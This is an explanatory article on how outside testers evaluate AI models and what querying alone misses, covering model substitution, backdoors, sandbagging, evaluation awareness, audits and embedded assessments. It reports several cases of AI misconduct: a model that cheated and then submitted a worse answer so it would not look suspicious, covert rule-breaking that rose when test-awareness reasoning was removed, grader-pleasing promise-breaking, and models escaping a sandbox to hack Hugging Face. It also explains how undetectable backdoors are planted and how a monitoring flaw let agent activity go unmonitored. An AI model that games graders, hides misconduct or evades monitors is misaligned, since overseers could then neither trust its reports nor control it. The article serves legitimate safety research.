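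In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) therefore designed a check that uses only the text of the reply. They look for prompts where the two most likely tokens have equal logits, so each appears half the time. At a temperature of 0.001, raising one logit by 0.01 makes that token more than 99.99% likely, so a tiny change in the model is enough to make the other token disappear from the replies. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. The public changelog of the hosting company Together AI confirmed one of these changes. The company had started sending requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion.

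The risk is greater with unofficial resellers, which offer well-known models at a discount or in countries where the developers do not sell them. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. They audited 24 endpoints from three of the services by sending chosen queries and comparing the replies with those of known models. Eleven endpoints failed this identity test, and three more differed substantially from the official versions. The test is probabilistic, so a failure is evidence that the model was substituted but does not prove it.

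The differences were large enough to reverse a study's conclusions. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% on medical exam questions through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. In safety tests, some resold endpoints gave less harmful replies than the official model, while others had harmfulness scores nearly twice as high. A researcher testing through a reseller could therefore miss a weakness in the official model, or report a jailbreak that does not work on it.

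### When the model is no longer available

A provider that announces its changes can still make a test impossible to repeat by retiring the model. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in 74,029 language technology papers published between 2018 and 2026 in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive. Of these, 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 71.6% of that group relied on at least one model version that the provider had deprecated (marked for retirement), and 34.3% relied on at least one that it had shut down. For 1,348 papers, the providers had shut down every such model the paper used.

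Only 14% of the mentions of these closed models named an exact snapshot, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" instead of "GPT-4o". Without the snapshot name, readers cannot be sure which version produced a result, even while the model family is still available.

The sample covers language-technology research in general, so the shares for safety papers could differ. Dong and colleagues used a language model to extract the model names, and it was 94.6% accurate in a manual check of 100 papers. They consider their figures lower bounds because they could not match vague names such as "ChatGPT" to a version.

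After a provider shuts down a model's endpoint, researchers can't run that model on tests written later, so they can't use those tests to find out whether newer models are safer than it was. Testers who keep a copy of an open-weight model avoid this problem. The shutdown matters less for assessing direct threats, because a model's weak safeguards no longer pose one if nobody can use it.

### Who sees the questions

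Anyone who tests a model through its developer's endpoint sends the developer the test questions and, in an agent test, the tool descriptions and the results of each command. Unless the developer has agreed not to keep this material, it could end up in training data or guide changes to the filters. Later models might then score well, or refuse more reliably, on the test's questions without behaving any differently on new ones.

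Exposure also makes it possible to treat test queries differently. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues note that a provider could recognise their monitoring requests and keep the replies to those constant while changing everything else. They think this would risk creating inconsistencies that users could detect, and would damage the provider's reputation if it came out. (A model may also change its own conduct when it recognises a test, which is a separate problem.)

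Testers can ask for a contract that forbids the provider to store or train on their queries, though they usually can't verify that it complies. They can also hold back some questions for later models. If a new model does much better on the old questions than on equally difficult unused ones, a likely explanation is that the old ones were in its training data. Running an open-weight model on private machines avoids sending the questions to a provider.

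### What a report should record

Dong and colleagues propose a checklist for papers that use hosted models, covering the access route, the model's retirement status, plans for replication and cost. With Miller's statistical advice and a few additions for safety testing, a report should record:

- the exact model version, the host, the dates of testing and the result of any check for changes during that time
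- the system prompt, temperature, reasoning setting, tools, token limit and active filters
- the number of questions, any groups of related questions, the attempts at each, the number of refusals and the confidence interval
- the tokens used and the approximate cost
- the model's retirement date, if the provider has announced one, and how others could check the result afterwards, for example from saved replies or with a named open-weight substitute
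- who could see the test questions, and whether they agreed not to keep them

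## What can testing from outside miss?

A model can pass every test an outside tester runs and still have a serious fault. The tester may never send the input that triggers the fault. The model may recognise the test and behave better than usual. Or it may give the right answers for a reason that would lead it to act badly in other circumstances.

### Inputs that nobody sends

Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the inputs that a language model accepts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ particles in the observable universe. Che, Casper and colleagues make a similar comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) and point out that a model's worst behaviour may be worse than anything testers find. Passing every test is therefore weak evidence that a model has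 no faults with rare triggers.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest trainer can plant a fault, called a backdoor, that no feasible amount of querying would reveal. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company builds in a backdoor so that a tiny change to an application, such as to the last digits of the amount requested, guarantees approval. The company could then charge applicants to tell them what to change.

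The backdoor relies on digital signatures, which are codes that prove who sent a message. Anyone can check a signature, but only someone with a secret key can make a valid one. The altered model checks each application for a signature hidden in its details. If it finds a valid one, it gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise, it answers as the original model would. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ. Querying both models and comparing their answers would not help. Seeing some of the company's altered applications would not help either, because a signature for one application does not work on another.

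The proof assumes that whoever trains the model is malicious, nobody can forge the signatures, and the tester has realistic computing power. It applies to classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, not to chatbots. It shows that such a backdoor is possible, but not that anyone has planted one in a commercial model.

For two simple types of model, Goldwasser and colleagues also designed backdoors that stay hidden even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the normal procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. To tell the altered model from a clean one, a tester would have to solve a mathematical problem that the researchers assume is too hard for any efficient program. They suggest defences that do not require finding the backdoor, such as adding random noise to each input to disrupt any trigger. Adding noise works only if the defender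 knows roughly how much the trainer changes an input to trigger the backdoor.

An attacker who can only slip bad examples into the training data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on such examples. The model has to learn the secret rule from the examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could learn it too by repeating the training. A rule too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard to plant. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction. However, the defender in this argument has the weights and already knows examples of the trigger, so the result does not help an outside tester who has no reason to suspect a backdoor.

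Simpler hidden behaviour can also escape notice. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favour one politician in narrow circumstances. Five sets of test prompts did not reveal this unless the testers already knew which politician the models favoured.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark among the models that have speculated in their reasoning about whether they are being tested. A model can recognise a test without behaving differently, so researchers also have to check whether this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

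Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 to see whether thinking about being in a test changed how often it took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. When they removed this reasoning, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted it, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. If o3 rarely thinks about tests in ordinary use, a standard test could have missed almost half of its covert actions.

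For this experiment, the researchers had to edit the model's reasoning and let the model continue from the edited version. They did not need the weights to do this, but standard black-box access does not allow it.

Reading a model's reasoning reveals only the awareness stated there. Anthropic looked for unspoken awareness in Claude Mythos Preview using probes on the activations and a tool that turns activations into text. These found unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in only 0.8%. Anyone with the raw chain of thought could have found the spoken cases, but finding the others required access to activations. The 6.5% is less certain than the 0.8%, because there is no independent record of what the model recognised to check the tools against.

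When Anthropic suppressed the activations linked to evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, some kinds of misconduct became more common. Suppressing the activations required changing the models' internals while they ran.

Apollo Research argues that evaluators should assume evaluation awareness affects every black-box result. It wants developers to give evaluators access to raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, and activations, as well as an endpoint that lets them reduce the model's evaluation awareness. A tester using such an endpoint would still only send and read text, while the developer's servers altered the activations.

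Apollo Research tests models for leading developers, so it would benefit from the access it recommends. Its figures are good evidence that a model's awareness of being tested can distort tests of its conduct. They are weaker evidence for the claim about every result, because a model cannot fake an ability it lacks. If a model breaks into a test network, it has that ability whether or not it recognised the test.

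A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may be sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than it could). *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos. A model had obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was hiding its cheating more than its ability, but its score was still misleading.

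Developers can cause hidden underperformance even in a model that isn't scheming. Taylor and colleagues point out that this could happen by accident, for instance if a developer tries to remove dangerous knowledge but only suppresses it. Training a model to stop refusing could also lead it to give poor answers instead of refusing openly. A dishonest developer could deliberately train a model to do badly on safety tests.

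### The same answer for different reasons

Suppose a model always reports its work honestly. It may do this because its developer wants honesty, or because it expects honesty to earn a high score from the grader, the automated process that scores its work. Its reports would be the same in both cases as long as the grader rewarded honesty. In the second case, they could change if the model came to believe that the grader rewarded something else, or that no grader was watching. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

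A tester could tell the model in a prompt what the grader wants, but the model may not believe the statement, or it may recognise the test and do what it thinks the tester hopes to see. When researchers tried this, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote the code that the prompt said users preferred.

The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by training them on thousands of fictional documents they had written, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, describing what the grader rewards and what OpenAI's leadership wants. One copy of a model was trained on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, and another on documents with these preferences swapped. The documents did not describe how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate.

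Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. The researchers ran this experiment on an early and a late checkpoint from an o3 training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
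|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's behavior depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. A tester who saw only the copy that kept its promise 91% of the time could have concluded that the model valued honesty.

Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They compared log-odds, because a rate that is already near 0% or 100% has little room to move:

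gap = ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₂ / (1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ is how often the model makes a choice when it believes the grader prefers it, and p₂ is how often it makes that choice when it believes the grader prefers the alternative. By this measure, the gap in the promise experiment grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The gap for coding style, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, also tended to grow during training. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set users against the leadership and didn't mention the grader.

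To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. An earlier design had failed this check. It described only one party's wishes, and the models assumed that the other parties wanted the same thing, so their behaviour did not show whom they were trying to please.

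The method requires training the model but not having its weights. A developer could let outsiders use it by offering checkpoints and a fine-tuning interface that accepts ordinary documents. The results apply to coding tasks and to versions of o3 without safety training, so they do not show how reward-seeking the released model was. The researchers also could not rule out that some feature of the documents made one party's wishes more persuasive.

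Reading the model's reasoning would have caught only some of this behaviour. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted to please it in 39% to 42%. The model therefore acted to please the grader without reasoning about it in at least 7% of transcripts.

### Teams searching for a hidden objective

Researchers can measure the value of deeper access by planting a fault in a model and seeing which investigators find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its work was scored and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*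 (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that access to the weights and training data led to success, while the team limited to an API failed.

This supports the case for deeper access, but only one team worked through an API, and another team might have done better. The comparison also combined access to the training data with access to the weights, so it does not show how much the weights alone would have helped. A developer could share training data without releasing the weights.

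The sandbagging exercise by Taylor and colleagues, which used password-locked models, gives a less clear comparison. The investigators classified only one of the five models correctly, and they mislabeled all three harmless models as sandbaggers. Labeling every model a sandbagger would have given two correct answers. The investigators had probes as well as prompts and transcripts, so their poor result cannot be attributed to querying alone.

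The probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model on many tasks. But the team that built the models had given some of them harmless quirks, such as frequent double negatives. These quirks caused false alarms, so the investigators did not know which signals to trust.

In an easier practice round, the investigators had only prompts, transcripts and 40 person-hours. Their methods mostly worked, though they missed one sandbagging model. The main difference between the rounds was how hard the other team tried to fool them. It made only a token effort in the practice round, but in the final round it trained models to copy the answers of a real, weaker model, which made them much harder to detect.

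Retraining reliably brought out the hidden abilities when it used the kind of task on which the model was sandbagging, but not when it used other tasks or trained the model not to refuse. Testers with a fine-tuning interface therefore also need good examples for each ability they want to check.

### When queries work better than internals

The exercises with human teams involved few models and few investigators. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or making up citations, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and made ten guesses at the end of every run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

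The agent could always hold ordinary conversations with the model. The table shows how often it succeeded with some of the extra tools.

| Extra tool | What it requires | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | An ordinary chat endpoint | 35.5% |
| A second model writes varied texts for the target to continue | An endpoint that accepts text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| A second model sets up conversations in which the target writes the user's next message | An endpoint that accepts text outside the chat format | 53.2% |
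| A second model writes varied opening words for the target's reply | An endpoint that lets testers begin the reply | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated Petri audits | An ordinary chat endpoint | 30.9% |
| Pushing the target's activations towards honesty | Ability to change activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box, ahead of all five that used the model's internals. But those three need more than a normal chat endpoint, so an outsider limited to ordinary conversations would have been closer to 35.5%.

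The results also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Some had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. The best tools helped most with the models trained on documents, where the text-continuation tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs. The hardest cases were the models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. For those, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, whether it used queries or the model's internals.

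Access to internals did help with some behaviours. One model was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this in one of 16 runs through ordinary conversation, in eight with a tool that breaks activations into recognisable concepts, and in 14 with a tool that describes activations in words. But two of the black-box tools succeeded 15 times. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. None of the internal tools revealed this. Having the model write the user's messages revealed it in 15 of 16 runs, because the invented users often said they worked at Anthropic.

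These results come from a fairly small AI investigator, and a more capable one might get more out of both the internal and the black-box tools. In one case, the model's fault was cheating on programming tests. The internal tool pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. It also used black-box tools badly. Without a second model to write varied inputs, the same three techniques were no better than ordinary chat.

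The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that this kind of narrow training changes only a small, recognisable part of a model's internals. That should have helped the internal tools, which makes their poor results more notable.

### Retraining a model to find what it hides

Deeper access has a clearer advantage when testers want to know whether a model still has knowledge that its developer tried to remove. Che and colleagues used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model. They saved the model at several stages of each method, which gave them 64 models, and added one that other researchers had released. They then tested all 65 with five attacks that change the input and six that change the model's weights or activations.

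The table shows scores on the biology questions of the WMDP test, where random guessing scores about 25%.

| Removal method | Before any attack | Best attack on the input | Best attack on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

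A tester who could change only the input would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed nearly all of the knowledge. Brief retraining showed that most of it was still there. The only method that held up well, tamper attack resistance, also left the model less able to write fluent text.

The better of two forms of fine-tuning matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied an input attack that the researchers who developed the other tests had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65.

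The retraining used at most 128 examples and 16 weight updates. For six of the eight removal methods, a single update raised the score by more than 25 points. So little training is unlikely to have taught the models the subject from scratch, which suggests that the removal methods had left the knowledge in place.

The experiment is an imperfect comparison of black-box and white-box testing. Two of the five input attacks used gradients and a third used the model's probabilities, so a tester who could see only the model's text output would have had fewer options. But testers could do the fine-tuning without holding the weights, through a suitable training interface.

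The last column may greatly overstate the danger from a model that attackers cannot retrain, but it can still show the developer that the model has knowledge a better jailbreak could reach. Che and colleagues tested how well the results of some attacks predicted a model's worst result under input attacks. Including attacks on the model itself modestly raised the correlation between predicted and actual results, from 0.77 to 0.83.

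All the models came from Llama 3 8B, so these effects could be stronger or weaker in larger models. *TamperBench* (2026) has since gathered many such attacks and defences into one toolkit, which makes it easier to repeat the tests on other models.

### Is querying enough for an audit?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits, while Cen and Alur argue that it is the minimum auditors need. These positions are compatible, since Cen and Alur also say that black-box access is not enough in every context. Such access cannot show what the developer intended or whether the developer followed good practice, and it may not provide the evidence needed for a legal claim.

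Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones, but they want auditors to be able to use both, partly because the two find different failures. People and black-box programs tend to find jailbreaks written in natural language, while gradient-based searches can find nonsensical-looking strings that a person would be very unlikely to try.

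They also argue that a model's internals can provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers to suit a user's politics. Queries can produce examples of consistent answers, but the next question might be an exception. If the auditor's classifiers could not predict from the model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, the auditor would have stronger evidence that the model could not adapt its answers in this way, although a better classifier might still find the information.

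Researchers disagree about how much further access an audit should include. Cen and Alur think auditors often need extra information, such as log-probabilities, but that full access to the process of building a model is often unnecessary. They value tests that are cheap to repeat and work on any system, however the developer built it. Casper and colleagues put more weight on thoroughness. Three of them worked at Apollo Research, so their paper is not entirely independent of Apollo's case for deeper access.

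Cen later worked with Goyal and Ho to measure how much access to a model helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied the number of queries, the size of the auditor, and how much of the target model it could see. At the lowest level of access, the auditor saw only the output. Higher levels added the scores or probabilities behind the output, then the activations of one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output.

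Their results depended on the question:

- **Fairness.** The auditor estimated the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than access to internals, as one would expect for a property of the outputs.
- **Manipulated answers.** The auditor had to detect when a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Access was decisive, and the layers closest to the input helped most, presumably because they retain more information about what the model actually received.
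- **Lies.** The auditor had to tell whether a language model's reply was a lie. Seeing the layer nearest the output was crucial, but deeper layers added little. When the auditor faced kinds of lie that it had not trained on, more access did not always help.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors can sometimes make up for limited access with more queries or computing power. When a developer refuses to share activations, the two sides can therefore negotiate over queries and computing power instead. But the fairness and manipulation experiments used small classifiers the researchers had trained themselves, and the lie-detection experiment covered only four open-weight language models. The trade-offs they measured may not hold for the largest commercial systems. A dishonest developer who substituted a model's answers might also substitute its activations, so an auditor would need a way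 to check that the activations were real.

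## What access do outside testers get in practice?

How much an outside tester can do depends largely on their relationship with the developer. Anyone can buy an account and test the public product. A researcher can apply to a programme that relaxes some restrictions, and an evaluator can sign a contract to test a model before release. All three usually work through an endpoint. The table describes typical arrangements for closed models.

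| | Paid public account | Approved researcher | Evaluator under contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The released product | Usually a released model, sometimes one that refuses less | An unreleased version, sometimes with a helpful-only one |
| Time | As long as the model is on sale | As long as the approval lasts | Often days, sometimes weeks |
| Rate limits | The ordinary customer limits | Set by the programme | Set by the contract |
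| Filters | On | Relaxed for approved work | Often off for capability tests |
| Publication | No advance approval | Depends on the programme | Often after the developer's review |
| Risk of suspension | Highest, because testing can look like misuse | Lower for approved work | Low, because the developer has agreed to the tests |

The main advantage of a public account is independence, since the tester can publish without asking the developer. But as Charnock and colleagues point out, a tester who has to wait for the release can't warn anyone about a dangerous ability beforehand.

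OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026, vets cybersecurity researchers and gives those it approves more permissive models for defensive work. GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking score was much higher after OpenAI verified Kassianik and colleagues' account, which suggests that approval can make a large difference. The programme covers only cybersecurity, so it does not help with testing a model's knowledge of biology.

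Evaluators under contract get more access but give up some control over what they publish. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided API access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. It also answered a questionnaire. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account.

A review like this can leave the findings unchanged. After an earlier review, METR (2025) reported removing a reference to a draft paper because OpenAI considered drafts confidential. METR said its conclusions stayed the same, and readers know about the cut only because METR disclosed it.

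Evaluators who receive a model with lowered safeguards also have to contain it. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the intended boundaries of a cyber test.

### Legal protection for good-faith testing

To check whether a safeguard works, a tester has to send requests it is supposed to block. The developer may then suspend the tester's account or take legal action, even if the tester meant no harm.

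In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises to good-faith researchers: not to sue them for their research (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend their accounts for it (a technical safe harbour). The second promise matters even when a lawsuit is unlikely, because a researcher who loses an account cannot finish the study.

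An attacker could falsely claim to be doing research. A developer could ask researchers to register their plans in advance, but that would make them less independent. A company's promise not to take action against researchers also cannot stop a prosecutor or another company from doing so.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) suggests putting safe-harbour provisions in evaluators' contracts. In return, evaluators would have to tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a set number of hours. These provisions would not cover members of the public, who face the greatest risk of suspension but have no such contract.

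### "Appropriate" access under the EU Code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models. Developers that sign it commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code has three standards for what is appropriate: "best practice", which developers already accept; "the state of the art", which goes further; and "more innovative" methods, which go further still. The Code does not specify which kinds of model access meet each standard.

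It treats at least 20 business days (four working weeks) as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and AISI had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators with that little time may be unable to design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong.

A longer testing period also has drawbacks. It can delay a release and take up the developer's staff time, and the model may change so much in four weeks that the evaluators test a different version from the one released. Deeper access, such as log-probabilities, can make up for some of the time lost with a shorter period.

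Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level below.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Matching standard, in the authors' reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | An endpoint before release, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, raw chain of thought, and filters on or off | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, how well the safeguards work | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
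| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tuning on the tester's data, log-probabilities, choice of sampling method, the filters' verdicts | Tool and sampling settings, details of the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
| AL3 (white-box) | All activations and gradients, fine-tuning with the tester's loss function, direct access to the filters | Detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

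They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in capability, and AL3 for cases such as release decisions that depend on the results. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers today.

The last column is Charnock and colleagues' interpretation, and parts of it are inferred. For example, the Code requires developers to give evaluators the chain of thought and the least restricted versions of a model for monitoring after release. Charnock and colleagues reason that evaluators should probably get the same access before release, because the security risks are similar, but a developer could read the Code more narrowly. The researchers also worked from public information, so they may have missed more generous private arrangements.

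By this scale, the evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell short of AL1 on time alone. Charnock and colleagues put raw chain of thought in AL1, but Hurel and colleagues, who adopt the same three levels, put it in AL2.

### What developers risk by granting more

Hurel and colleagues work with the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. Their Access–Risk Matrix, published in May 2026, rates how much each kind of access could contribute to different security problems. The table shows part of the matrix.

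| Access | Stealing the model | Learning how to build a similar one | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Low | Not rated | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | Not rated | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | Not rated | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | High | Medium | Low | High |
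| Evaluation data and results | Not rated | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

The researchers consider changing internals the riskiest kind of access overall, because someone could insert a backdoor or remove safeguards. Querying is among the least risky, but a competitor can still use it to train a model on another model's replies. In 2025, OpenAI said the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this through large-scale automated querying. Safety testers also send large numbers of automated queries, so a developer has to know who is sending queries and why.

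A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, not that the attack is likely. For example, querying is rated high for bypassing safeguards, but any paying customer can already try a jailbreak, so giving an evaluator an ordinary endpoint adds little to that risk. A helpful-only endpoint adds more, because anyone who stole the evaluator's login could use a model that does not refuse.

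Google supported the project and people from AI companies took part in its workshops, so developers had some influence over a study of what they risk by granting access. The ratings are expert judgements rather than counts of incidents, and Hurel and colleagues describe them as indicative. The matrix also leaves out the benefits of access, so a developer cannot use it alone to decide what access to grant.

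Few of the study's examples involve outside evaluators. The closest example is Meta's release of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluators' logins expire automatically, that each evaluator get only the access a test requires, and that developers keep logs of what evaluators do.

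### Questions about internal use

AI companies use their strongest models to write code, run experiments and monitor other models, often before the public can use them. The risks depend partly on how the company sets up and supervises these agents. An outside tester with an endpoint cannot find out:

- which of the company's systems the agents can reach, and what they have permission to change
- whether monitoring covers all of the agents' important work
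- whether staff review the alerts and act on them
- whether the agents have already tried to get around their restrictions

Outside testers can use an endpoint to show that a model can break out of a test sandbox, but not whether it could break out of the one its developer uses. Even with a copy of the weights, they would need access to the developer's systems, records and staff to find that out.

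*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of such access in March 2026, when a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. One flaw was that changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, which made that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR said the flaw would have been very hard to notice without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

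In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a sandbox during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development. Endpoint access to those earlier models might have revealed their hacking ability, but not the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring.

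METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They could request more records and ask staff how OpenAI had put the data together. But they could not query the model involved, which an ordinary outside tester would have been able to do, or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

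### The pledges of September 2026

Until September 2026, most outside evaluators tested models through an API shortly before release. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" too. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. The AI Evaluator Forum endorsed the idea and set out minimum conditions for credible assessments.

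Charnock, Williams and colleagues define employee-like access more precisely in a paper published later that month through the research organisation GovAI. They say evaluators should be able to see what employees doing similar risk assessments, or senior alignment researchers, can see. A developer that refuses a request should give a specific reason.

Some other industries also have on-site inspections. European Central Bank inspectors, for example, get a lockable office at the bank they are inspecting and read-only access to relevant systems. On-site work can be safer for an AI developer than opening the same systems over the internet, though evaluators may overhear or see things unrelated to their task. To protect trade secrets, the developer can require evaluators to use company computers and agree to wait before joining a competitor.

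Developers may also worry about what evaluators will find. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Embedded assessments are voluntary, so a company can avoid the legal and reputational risks of one by refusing it.

OpenAI published principles for outside assessors on 22 September. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test* that the principles give developers time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions. One of the four areas OpenAI wants tested is its safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that it is adequately managing the risks of an activity.

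### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** is investigating whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** is looking for misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can sample checkpoints, read training records and set its own priorities within that run.
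- **Transluce**, an AI research organisation, is reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work.
- **Goodfire**, an interpretability company, is analysing models' internals to help monitor and debug training.

Apollo Research's terms are public in some detail, through its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The table compares these terms with GovAI's answers to seven questions about how to design an embedded assessment.

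| Question | GovAI's recommendation | Apollo's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on them, and model alignment | Covert subversion during training, tests and internal use, and whether it would be detectable |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff and documents, on a par with similar employees | Selected models, checkpoints, data and monitoring records, and some staff |
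| How long does it last? | Continuous | Four months, with a team of six |
| When does it happen? | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents | One pilot in two stages |
| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence and legal protection agreed in advance | Access rules agreed in advance, with OpenAI protocols on security and conflicts of interest |
| What do they publish? | Detailed reports at least every three months | Two reports |
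| Who hears about serious problems? | A senior safety employee, then the board, and the government if other measures fail | OpenAI's protocols include oversight and dispute resolution |

The two are similar on redactions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

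Conversations with staff are more restricted. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This might deter employees from raising concerns about management.

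Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages, where they might learn about problems they had not thought to ask about. OpenAI responded that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

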